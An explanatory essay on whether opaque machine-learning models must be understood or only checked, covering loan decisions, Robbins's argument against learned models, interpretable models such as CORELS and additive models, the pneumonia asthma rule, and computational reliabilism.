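# Explainability versus verifiability: must an AI system be understood, or only checked?

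## What is the difference between understanding a system and checking it?

Before relying on an artificial intelligence (AI) system, people may ask that it be explainable, meaning that they can find out why it gives its outputs, or verifiable, meaning that they can find out whether those outputs are correct. People rarely have to choose between the two with ordinary software, because a programmer wrote the rules and can usually read them. Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, produces working programs whose rules no person wrote, which has led to a long argument over whether people must understand such programs or need only check their results. Official opinion has tended to favour understanding. Microsoft, Google, the World Economic Forum and the drafters of the European Union's AI ethics guidelines had all adopted some principle of "explicability" before the philosopher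 Robbins (2019) argued against the idea in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*.

### One loan, decided twice

Suppose a woman who earns 3,400 euros a month and owes money on a car asks a bank for a loan. The bank uses a rule that Robbins (2025) gives as a deliberately crude example in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*. It approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, or more than 3,000 with no debt, and refuses everyone else. The bank refuses her because she earns too little to qualify while in debt. A clerk can explain this in a sentence and add that she would get the loan if she paid off the car. Because she knows the rule, she can also argue against it if she thinks it is silly.

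Now suppose that the bank replaces the rule with a program that its engineers have fitted to the records of former borrowers. The program takes the same application, along with perhaps eighty further items such as the age of her accounts and the number of late payments, and outputs 0.23, an estimated probability that she will default. The bank refuses anyone above 0.20, so it refuses her again, but this time the clerk cannot find a sentence in the program that says why. The program is a *learned model*, meaning that training on data fixed its behaviour and nobody wrote that behaviour out as rules.

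Training itself is not mysterious. The most common kind of learned model today is the neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected processing units, where each connection has a strength called a weight. The engineers choose the number of layers and units and start the weights at random values. They then feed in the record of a past borrower. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights on its connections, adds up the results and passes a simple function of the sum to the next layer, until the last unit gives a probability of default, *p*. The record also shows what actually happened, *y*, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. This independently known right answer is the *ground truth*. The training program turns the gap between *p* and *y* into an error, *L*, and works out for every weight *w* how *L*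 would change if *w* changed slightly. It then moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the error:

*w* → *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small step size. The engineers then move to the next borrower's record, and after many passes through the records they stop and keep the final weights.

Nobody tells the program that debt counts against an applicant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, says that people specify how such a model learns but leave open what it learns. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the strategies its language models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

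### Why having all the numbers is not enough

The bank can print out every weight in its model, so in one sense it has a complete description of the model. But the model is still an *opaque model*, which is a learned model whose computations people can inspect but not understand, because there are too many of them or they are too unlike human concepts.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) treats a model's source code and published weights as a complete, error-free explanation of its behaviour, then considers whether anyone could read it. A chatbot model with 7 billion weights, small by the standards of 2026, comes to 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight, or 28 billion at 4 bits per weight. To read even the 4-bit version in a year, a person would have to take in nearly 900 bits every second, day and night.

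A loan model may be far smaller, with a few thousand weights, and a clerk with a calculator could work through one application by hand. But the clerk would end up with 0.23, which the bank already had. In the hand-written rule, the word "debt" stands for debt, but each unit in the network's first layer mixes the debt figure with the eighty other items, and the later layers mix the mixtures. A weight in the third layer therefore multiplies a quantity that nobody has a word for. This is why, as Robbins says, looking at a model's layers and weights leaves even its programmers lost. Páez goes further in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, saying that someone could examine all the training data, every weight and the whole structure of the network and still not understand a particular decision.

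The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that her file resembled the files of people who defaulted. Robbins finds answers of this type unsatisfying. The bank could say the same to everyone it turns down, and the applicant wants to know which features of her own file made the difference.

Opacity is a different problem from secrecy, although the two often occur together. A bank could keep the two-line salary rule secret, but anyone who obtained it could easily understand it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, points out that an organisation that rents a large model from a vendor over the internet usually cannot see the weights. Disclosing the weights would end the secrecy, but the model would still be opaque.

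### Four things to understand or check

Much of the early writing on this subject used the word "interpretability" to mean several different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed that literature and found authors who called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. They also wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, fairness and the discovery of causes. Lipton distinguished *transparency*, which is about how a model works, from *post-hoc interpretation*, which is about what else people can learn from a model after the fact. Transparency could apply to the training algorithm, to parts of the model or to the whole model. Lipton asked that anyone who calls a model interpretable first say which meaning they intend.

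In the loan example, the training procedure, the trained model, the single output (0.23, refused) and any explanation of that output are separate things. A person can understand or check one of them and know almost nothing about the others.

People understand the training procedure fairly well because they wrote it, but how well depends on the model. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks, only methods that work well in practice. Checking the procedure means auditing what went into it, such as whether the records were accurate or covered the kinds of people who now apply. A bank could publish all of this and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular applicant.

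The gap between understanding and checking is widest for the trained model. Lipton offers two tests of understanding. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each input, weight and step has a plain meaning of its own. Checking the model requires neither. For example, the bank sets aside 1,000 past loans that were not used in training, runs the model on them and compares its outputs with what the borrowers did. If 870 match, the model scores 87 percent. Such a score is called a *metric*. Lipton observes that the usual metrics need only predictions and the correct answers, so they are as easy to compute for an opaque model as for a simple one. He infers that people who have the score and still ask for an interpretation must want something the score leaves out. An employer, for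 instance, wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and lawful, but has no simple formula for ethics or lawfulness.

A system can have a readable rule without a good score, or the reverse. *Beyond Explainability* (2025) treats the validity of a system's outputs and its explainability as separate properties, and warns that people may trust a highly explainable system even when its outputs are unreliable. The salary rule could easily be an example. Anyone can understand it, but it would reject a careful borrower who earns 4,900 euros and still owes a few hundred on a student loan.

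The 87 percent figure describes the model as a whole, so it is of little use for checking the output for this applicant. Sometimes the ground truth for a single case is available. If a model labels a mole as cancerous, to use an example from Robbins, a doctor can take a biopsy. In other cases people have a *specification*, an exact statement of what a correct output is. They can check an alphabetical list by confirming that every name is still there and in its proper place, whatever program sorted it. Both kinds of check are difficult for loans. A bank can specify parts of a good decision, such as a ceiling on repayments as a share of income, but not the whole of it. The ground truth for a refusal never becomes available, because a woman who does not get the money cannot show that she would have paid it back.

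The explanation is usually easy to understand, since it may be one sentence long: "We refused the loan because your debt is too high for your income." Checking it involves two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the debt is in fact high, and whether the debt pushed the model's output above 0.20. Her payslips and statements will show only whether the debt is high. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what caused the output, and Schuster and Boge (2025) make this a necessary condition for trusting an explanation. The complete list of weights is faithful but unreadable, and the readable sentence about debt may not be faithful.

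### A cause and a justification

The sentence about debt could also be a good reason for refusing the loan without having played any part in the refusal. Robbins illustrates this with a chess player who makes a move because it leaves the pieces looking nicely balanced. That is the true explanation of the move, but it is a worthless reason for making it. The move may still happen to be the best one available, in which case there is a sound reason for it that the player never thought of. Even then, nobody who knew how the player chose it would ask them for advice on the next move.

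A *justification* is a reason why an output is correct or acceptable, whether or not it played any part in producing that output. The *acceptable considerations* are the factors that may properly appear in a justification. For a loan, these include debt and income but not skin colour. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) draw the same distinction in *Justifiability and AI*, using terms from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason moves somebody to act, and a normative reason counts in favour of the act. Their example is a man who gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His motive completely explains what he did but does not justify it, since his own doctor could have run the test without putting anyone else at risk.

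For the bank, the difference determines who can do the checking. An experienced loan officer can judge whether a debt of that size justifies a refusal without knowing how the model works. But she can't tell from her lending experience whether the debt caused the model to give 0.23. She might have an excellent justification on file even though the output depended on the applicant's postcode. The model would then have given the right answer for a bad reason, and the same reason could lead the bank to refuse another applicant from that postcode who has no such debt.

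### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way to avoid the difficulty is to use an *interpretable model*, a learned model simple enough for people to read its rule, such as a short decision tree or a points score. Training fits it to data just as it fits a network, so a learned model does not have to be opaque. Credit scoring has used such models for years. Lipton cites a technical report by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which gives interpretability as a motive for using logistic regression. This method turns a weighted sum of inputs, including the debt ratio and the number of late payments, into a probability, and anyone with the weights can see what each input contributes. When the bank reads an applicant the relevant lines of such a model, the explanation is faithful because those lines produced the score.

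A model with a simple form can still be hard to understand. A linear model with thousands of inputs is as hard to follow as a neural network, and Lipton thinks a compact network may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. Even a single weight can mislead a reader. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

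The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of why it gave an output, produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. The best-known separate methods are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and those that use Shapley values to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer. The result tends to be fluent and well organised, and according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* most users cannot tell it from genuine reasoning. Lipton remarks that humans, too, may well decide by one process and explain by another. University admissions officers, for example, have been known to cite "leadership" when the real reason was race or sex. Post-hoc explanation lets the bank keep all of the opaque model's accuracy,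 but the explanation is separate from the computation, so someone has to establish that the two agree.

### What is in dispute

The debate raises two questions. The first is whether knowing which considerations are acceptable is enough to justify using a learned model. An explanation that mentions debt is useful only to someone who already knows that debt is an acceptable consideration. But Robbins argues that a bank with a full list of acceptable considerations might as well write the rule by hand. The second question is whether anyone can verify an explanation without knowing the algorithm the model actually runs. Lipton raised this problem when discussing European proposals for a right to explanation, and left open how one could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". *Put it to the Test* (2025) calls for explanations that people can test, at least where scientists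 hope to learn something from them.

Supporters of explicability principles, and many researchers who build interpretable models, want people to be able to follow a system's reasons before relying on it for serious decisions. Others would accept a good record of tested results. Some of them appeal to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even when the believer cannot explain how the process works. Robbins would keep opaque models out of any decision that calls for an explanation, while Babic and colleagues would trust an opaque model if it is reliable and its results are ethically defensible.

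## If we already know which reasons are acceptable, why use a learned model?

Robbins made his case for the hand-written rule in 2019. He called it a catch-22, after Joseph Heller's novel, in which an airman may stop flying bombing missions if he is insane but proves his sanity by asking to stop. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision that can seriously harm someone needs an explanation.
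2. An explanation helps only a person who can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones.
3. A person who can tell them apart could write the acceptable ones into an ordinary program.
4. So a learned model is redundant for any decision that needs an explanation.

Robbins imagines a lender that spends millions making its opaque loan model explainable without reducing its power. The model rejects one applicant, and the explanation given is that he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer overrules the decision. The model accepts another applicant because she has little debt relative to her savings and a high income relative to her rent, and the officer agrees. Both times, the officer relied on knowledge he had before the model produced anything. The lender could therefore have saved the money by writing a program by hand that used debt,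 savings, income and rent, and left out height and neighbourhood.

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which reasons are acceptable. Robbins gives the example of a medical model that bases a diagnosis partly on a very specific eye colour. Doctors would not know at first whether that was a good reason, but they could test it, and if the eye colour did indicate the disease, they would have learned something. But Robbins says that doctors or an ordinary program could then use eye colour in diagnosis, so there would still be no need to let the learned model decide.

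### What the officer has to know

Few people in this debate would dispute the first premise for loans, although Babic and colleagues would accept a justification in place of an explanation. The second premise is reasonable if the explanation is meant, as Robbins intends, to let the model's operator accept, challenge or overrule its output. But explanations can also help applicants. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with 2,000 euros less debt can act on that without having an opinion on whether banks should consider debt. Robbins mentions this use in a footnote and treats it as a separate goal.

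Even for the officer, the second premise requires less knowledge than it seems to, because people can recognize a bad reason when they see it without having listed it beforehand. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes a study of models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Many of them relied on text markers in the image or on the position of the patient's shoulders. Nobody writing a diagnostic program by hand would think to add an instruction to ignore the shoulders, but any radiologist who saw that a model relied on them would reject that reason.

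The third premise is the doubtful one. Suppose the bank has settled on two permitted factors. The debt ratio, *D*, is an applicant's total debt divided by her yearly income, and the income ratio, *R*, is her monthly income divided by her monthly rent. The woman who earns 3,400 euros a month earns 40,800 a year. If she owes 12,240 euros and pays 1,000 in rent, then *D* = 0.30 and *R* = 3.4. A second applicant has heavier debts but much more to spare each month, with *D* = 0.45 and *R* = 6.0. Here are four rules the bank might write:

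| Approve the loan if | First applicant (*D* = 0.30, *R* = 3.4) | Second applicant (*D* = 0.45, *R* = 6.0) |
|---|---|---|
| *D* ≤ 0.35 and *R* ≥ 3 | approved | refused |
| *D* ≤ 0.25 and *R* ≥ 3 | refused | refused |
| *R* − 12*D* ≥ 0 | refused (3.4 − 3.6 = −0.2) | approved (6.0 − 5.4 = 0.6) |
| *D* ≤ 0.32, or *D* ≤ 0.50 and *R* ≥ 4 | approved | approved |

All four rules use only permitted factors, and each refusal comes with an explanation the officer would accept, that the debt is too high for the income. Yet the rules produce every possible combination of decisions on these two people. The rule with fixed limits of 0.35 and 3 approves only the first applicant and the weighted rule approves only the second, so the rules differ in more than strictness. The list of permitted factors does not settle where the limits lie, how much debt a given income offsets, or whether a high income should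 raise the debt limit. With ten factors and ten plausible limits for each, there are ten billion rules of the simplest kind alone.

OsloMet's blog post *AI and explainability, a non-problem?* defends Robbins but unintentionally shows the gap. It presents a program that rejects anyone whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 2 as the obvious replacement for a loan model. The post doesn't explain where the 2 comes from. A bank would normally get such a number by fitting it to records of who repaid, which is how machine learning works.

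Babic and colleagues made the same objection in a 2026 footnote. A law school might agree that only college grades and the score on the standard entrance test should count in admissions, without knowing which combination of the two identifies the most talented students. It could still use a learned model to find out. Babic and colleagues have no motive to be hard on Robbins, since they agree with him that the demand for reasons applies to the decision. They also point out that his catch would have strengthened their own case if it had been sound.

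The argument treats three kinds of knowledge as one. A person may know which reasons are forbidden, such as skin colour, and so can reject the explanation about the neighbourhood. He may know which reasons are permitted, such as debt and income, and so can accept the other explanation, at least provisionally. Or he may know the full rule, which gives the right decision for every possible application. Only the full rule makes a learned model redundant. The officer in Robbins's example just needs to know which reasons are forbidden and which are permitted.

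Robbins could answer that a good officer needs more than lists. He writes in his paper that an applicant who learns her debt-to-income ratio cannot tell whether it was *high enough* to justify a refusal, and that this judgement takes knowledge of lending. An officer who could make that judgement correctly for any file, taking all the other items into account, would know something close to the full rule. So the third premise survives this objection if what he knows can be written into a program.

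### Judging without being able to write the rule

In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) thinks that people can often judge whether reasons are acceptable without being able to write a program that does the task. People easily recognise cats, and can tell whether somebody else has identified one correctly and on the right basis. But they cannot write down rules that pick out all and only cats, and cognitive scientists have put an enormous amount of work into finding out how human vision does it. Similarly, people can tell a good driver from a bad one and judge whether a driver acted for appropriate reasons, but would struggle to explain fully how they drive. Buijsman adds that this difficulty is why engineers turned to machine learning. He calls the claim that anyone who can evaluate explanations can also write the program "blatantly false", and concludes that it may still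 be reasonable to demand explanations of learned models when the stakes are high.

The driving example is better than the cat because it involves judging reasons. Someone who can see that a picture shows a cat is judging the output and hardly needs the model's reasons. But when a learner driver brakes in time, the examiner can often tell whether she had seen the cyclist or was merely lucky, and will fail her if it was luck. An experienced loan officer may similarly be able to judge whether the debt in each file is too high in the circumstances without being able to state the rule he follows. An obvious way to turn his ability into a program is to record his verdicts on a few thousand files and fit a model to them, but that is machine learning again.

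Robbins has conceded much of this himself. In 2019 he wrote that doctors find it difficult to describe what a malignant mole looks like, and that a hand-written program can go badly wrong in situations its designers did not foresee. By 2025 he was saying that people cannot easily state what features a picture of a cat must have, or what patterns distinguish one handwritten digit from another. He argues that these outputs need no explanation, since a doctor can order a biopsy and anyone can look at the picture. That is a fair answer for moles and cats, but it does not help with hiring, where he accepts that committees may reasonably disagree about how much weight each consideration deserves, or with loans, the example he used to build the catch.

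Buijsman's reply, however, depends on people recognising a good or bad reason when they see one. An examiner can do so because the learner sees the road much as he does, but a learned model may use patterns that nobody would recognise. Robbins points out in a later paper that a bank would not give its model the applicants' race, but the model could infer it from addresses, names or some combination of features that nobody knows to be connected with race. Some patterns would have no name in any human language. If the explanation of a refusal is a particular mixture of thirty account figures, the officer cannot say whether it is acceptable, however much experience he has in lending.

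The catch still fails despite this difficulty. Nobody can hard-code a pattern that nobody can recognise, so a model that uses one does something people could not have done without it. But we can no longer hope that the explanation will help. In 2019 Robbins argued that people who can use an explanation do not need the model. In 2025 he argued something closer to the reverse, that the patterns that make a complex model worth having are the ones whose explanations people cannot use.

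Testing, which Robbins proposes for the eye colour case, helps less with proxies. Suppose the bank checks the mixture of thirty figures against its records and finds that it predicts default very well. It may predict well because it identifies applicants from a group that has long been poorer than others. The data can show how well the mixture predicts default, but not whether the bank may use it, because that is partly a moral question.

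### Learned models that people can read

Both of Robbins's papers set aside algorithms that explain themselves. The example in the earlier one is a set of rules that a programmer wrote by hand, so the choice appears to be between an opaque learned model and no learned model at all. An interpretable model is a third option. The bank could allow only its two permitted factors as inputs and let its past loans fix the numbers *a*, *b* and *c* in

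probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bD* − *cR*))

This is logistic regression, which credit scorers already use. The bank chooses the factors and estimates their weights from the records, and an officer can object if income seems to offset too much debt. In 2025 Robbins advised avoiding black-box models wherever a decision requires interpretability, which still permits logistic regression.

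The best-known advocate of such models is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) compares two ways of predicting whether someone will be arrested again after release. One is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that uses more than 130 factors. The other is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

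The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS learned it from data. CORELS searches for the list of rules *f* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*)

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical results to identify lists it can safely skip. For the Florida records, it found the best list in under a minute.

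The comparison is limited evidence about opaque learned models. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning method, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. So the case mainly shows that a short public rule can do as well as a long secret one. Rudin also cites broader studies, which tried many methods on many definitions of reoffending and found that readable and opaque models did about equally well.

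Short rules also leave less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype one item in a hundred, roughly seven in ten COMPAS questionnaires will contain a mistake. A readable model can still contain proxies, but people can see its inputs and dispute them. For example, the list treats young men more harshly than young women, which some people would forbid. It also uses age and criminal history, which Rudin says are correlated with race in all her data sets.

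Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical points score by hand, adding and dropping variables and rounding the weights. He knew plenty about what ought to count, but in the end he got help from RiskSLIM, a program that learns points scores from data and restricts every weight to a whole number between −10 and 10.

### The asthma rule

A well-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project, described by Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that linked a history of asthma to a *lower* risk of dying.

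The rule described the records correctly. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients, and hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. But a model that used the rule to choose whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that was saving them.

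The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They could have repaired that fault, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they left the networks out of the clinical trial because they had no way of knowing what else was wrong. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could change the weight it gave to asthma.

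Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and used a more flexible readable model. It has the form

*g*(risk) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *g* is a fixed function that converts a probability into a score, and β₀ is a constant. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that training fits to one fact about the patient, such as age, and a doctor can view it as a graph. Each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts, such as age and cancer, and appears as a coloured map. The finished model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the authors suspect that the same cause explains all three results. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds heart disease to the list. Caruana believes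 that the old neural network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had not learned them.

A list of acceptable considerations would not have caught the error. Any doctor would include asthma on such a list for pneumonia, so "history of asthma" would have passed as a reason. The error was to count it in favour of sending a patient home. The doctors knew that asthma should never count that way, but this was only part of the full rule. They had no formula for the other 45 facts, and apparently nobody thought to write down the part they knew until the model's rule appeared on a printout. Buijsman's distinction between judging and specifying fits this case better than it fits his example of cats.

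The case also counts against "test it, then hard-code it". Testing the asthma rule on the hospital records would have confirmed it, and hard-coding it would then have put the danger into a hand-written program. A useful test would have looked at what happens to asthmatics who stay at home, but the records contained few of them. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to collect better data. The rule is still right for some purposes, and Caruana points out that an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep it.

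Caruana's advice on factors such as race and sex follows the same pattern. He would leave them in the training data, make sure the model is readable, and then edit out what it has learned about them. He does not explain why deleting these factors from the data would be worse, but the likely reason is that a model trained without them can shift their effect onto proxies, where nobody will see it.

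The asthma rule was so odd that, in Caruana's words, nobody needs "a background in medicine to question this rule". Noticing it was a rather easy test, so it doesn't show how often doctors would spot a subtler mistake somewhere in 56 graphs.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Few hospitals or banks would want readable models if they were much less accurate. The pneumonia project seemed to show that they were. On one of its data sets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. On the other data set, which Caruana and colleagues reused, the gap was about 0.02, and their newer readable models closed it. They also used these models to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days,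 with data on several hundred thousand patients and thousands of facts about each.

| Model | Can people read it? | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Readmission (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single terms | yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | no | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | no | 0.849 | 0.784 |

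The last two models combine large numbers of decision trees. The best readable model beats both on pneumonia and ties with the better of the two on readmission. Logistic regression, the old-fashioned readable model, comes last on both tasks. So whether a readable model performs worse depends a good deal on which one people try.

Rudin goes further and calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as age, income or number of arrests. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model, which performed as well as the opaque entries and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods performed within 1 percent of each other on a fixed set of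 data. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data and wrong assumptions about it, and correcting those improved the predictions more than any change of method did.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect such results. A limited amount of data usually cannot single out one best model, so there may be a very large set of different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a model that people can read. She offers this as a hypothesis and admits that finding that model can take hard computation and experts in the field, which many organisations lack.

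Others think she underestimates how much accuracy interpretable models can sacrifice. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, support these models where they are useful but maintain that choosing one sometimes means accepting lower accuracy, in medicine and other fields, and that people should acknowledge this openly. Babic and colleagues (2026) add that an equally accurate simple model may not exist. One is most likely to exist when a few underlying quantities capture most of what matters in the data, and even then those quantities can be hard to find. They count genetic data, images and electronic health records among the cases where the model will be too complex to read. That seems too pessimistic for health records, given the readmission results. Their view is more plausible for images and text, because a single pixel or letter means nothing by itself and a short rule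 about pixels would explain nothing.

A readable form can also mislead. The usual explanation of a decision tree's output is the path of conditions that the case followed. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives an example in which two features determine the prediction regardless of the values of three others, and on some paths up to 60 percent of the features are redundant in this way. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that there is no upper limit to such redundancy. The long explanation is still correct, but a refused applicant who reads five conditions might spend a year trying to change three that made no difference. Programs can remove the redundant conditions, so this is a reason to process a tree's explanations before giving them to people rather than to prefer an opaque model.

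For images, researchers have tried a compromise. Rudin describes a neural network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of photographs it saw in training. It may label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows, and it displays the similarity scores that determine the label. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from. Grote discusses a similar network for mammograms, which imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. He doubts that very simple models are feasible in much of clinical medicine and expects more from these mixed designs. They are only partly readable, because a doctor can see which earlier case the network matched to a shadow on the scan, but the network learned its measure of similarity.

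## Is a good test record enough to rely on a model nobody understands?

When no readable model does a task well enough, a hospital or bank must decide whether good results are enough to justify using one that nobody understands. Medicine has long faced this choice, because doctors often learn that a treatment works before anyone learns how. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used that experience to defend opaque models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is certain why it works. They relied on experience of the drugs' benefits and, where available, on randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance. London thinks hospitals should choose diagnostic models on the same kind of evidence.

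He also points out that a good explanation can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. The reasoning was easy to follow, but clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong.

London would still limit each model to the tasks it has been tested for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He wants developers to try a model on data from several places, compare it with ordinary care in trials, and keep auditing it once it is in use. In his reading of the asthma case, the model predicted deaths under existing care quite well, but nobody had tested it for deciding whom to send home.

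Buijsman objects that aspirin and lithium are treatments, whereas a diagnostic model contributes to a decision. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still give reasons for prescribing it that her colleagues can examine, such as supporting trials and its success in patients with similar symptoms. Buijsman compares the model to an MRI scanner, a diagnostic tool whose workings people can explain in detail. He adds that London's examples of harmful theories show how much damage people can do when they make decisions for the wrong reasons, which is a motive for wanting to see the reasons.

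This reply is weaker than it looks, because the doctor's reason for prescribing lithium is itself a record of results, and she could give the same sort of reason for following a model. Buijsman admits that people may value a doctor's past successes more than her explanations. But London's comparison has a different weakness. One lithium tablet is much like another, so a trial tests what the next patient will swallow, whereas a model calculates a new output for every patient, and a trial measures how good those outputs are on average.

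### What a record has to include

*Computational reliabilism* is the most developed attempt to say when a record justifies belief in a model's outputs. Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*, and Durán and Jongsma (2021) extended it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they don't know how it reached the dose.

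The theory includes a comparison between a reliable system and a lucky one:

P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | the system is unreliable and was right by luck)

Both systems may have the same score so far, so people cannot tell them apart by score alone. Durán and Formanek therefore list four *reliability indicators*. The first is verification and validation, which for the dose program would mean comparing its answers with known solutions and experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result depends on an accident of how the developers built the model. The others are the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and the judgement of experts. None of them requires anyone to follow the model's calculation. Durán and Jongsma think a second program meant to reveal the calculation would not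 settle the matter, since people would then need a reason to trust that program too.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) sorts the indicators into three groups: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other researchers. To explain why technical performance is not enough, Durán uses the example of a notorious neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions. The network reached an AUC of 0.954, so it would usually rank a convicted person's face above an unconvicted person's. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the pictures.

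Durán considers the network unreliable despite these figures, because nothing connects it to what psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime. A more ordinary objection is that the network may have learned to tell the sources of the photographs apart, since most of the convicts' photographs came from the police and the others from the web. A test with photographs from a single source could have exposed that problem. But no test with these labels could show that the network detects criminality, because the labels record only whom the police wanted or the courts convicted.

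Durán's example of scrutiny by other researchers is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be dangerous for some patients. The system's developers largely accepted the warning, and the debate helped settle when people should rely on the system.

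Having so many indicators makes the theory more plausible but harder to apply. Durán acknowledges that indicators may conflict and that he has no complete account of how to weigh them. A hospital could not use the theory to decide whether to rely on a model that scores well but worries the experts. It is also unclear how much the theory depends on transparency. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that Durán and Jongsma reject transparency as a condition of trust and later call it necessary, though not sufficient. In their reply, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma present their theory as a genuine alternative to transparency. They add that trust comes in degrees and that their list of indicators is open to additions.

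Others doubt that any list of this kind could be enough. The philosopher Koskinen argues that we can rationally trust a researcher's results only if someone can, on request, describe the basis of the classifications behind them and explain individual ones. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that she overlooks how opaque human judgement is too. If her condition ruled out opaque models, it might also rule out much human expertise.

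### What people want explanations for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan reaches a similar conclusion by another route. She argues that people usually want an explanation for some further purpose, and that they should ask whether something else would serve that purpose equally well. Buijsman goes through the main purposes she considers, starting with justification. Here Krishnan argues that people who strictly demand explanations assume that reliabilism is wrong.

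Buijsman replies that a doctor who is justified in trusting a model may still wonder whether to trust the output in front of her. Models tend to do worse on unusual cases. Software can flag these cases, but Buijsman points out that it cannot identify which ones the model has handled sensibly. He thinks seeing the model's reasons might help, provided the doctor knows enough to judge them, though he suspects this is partly an empirical question.

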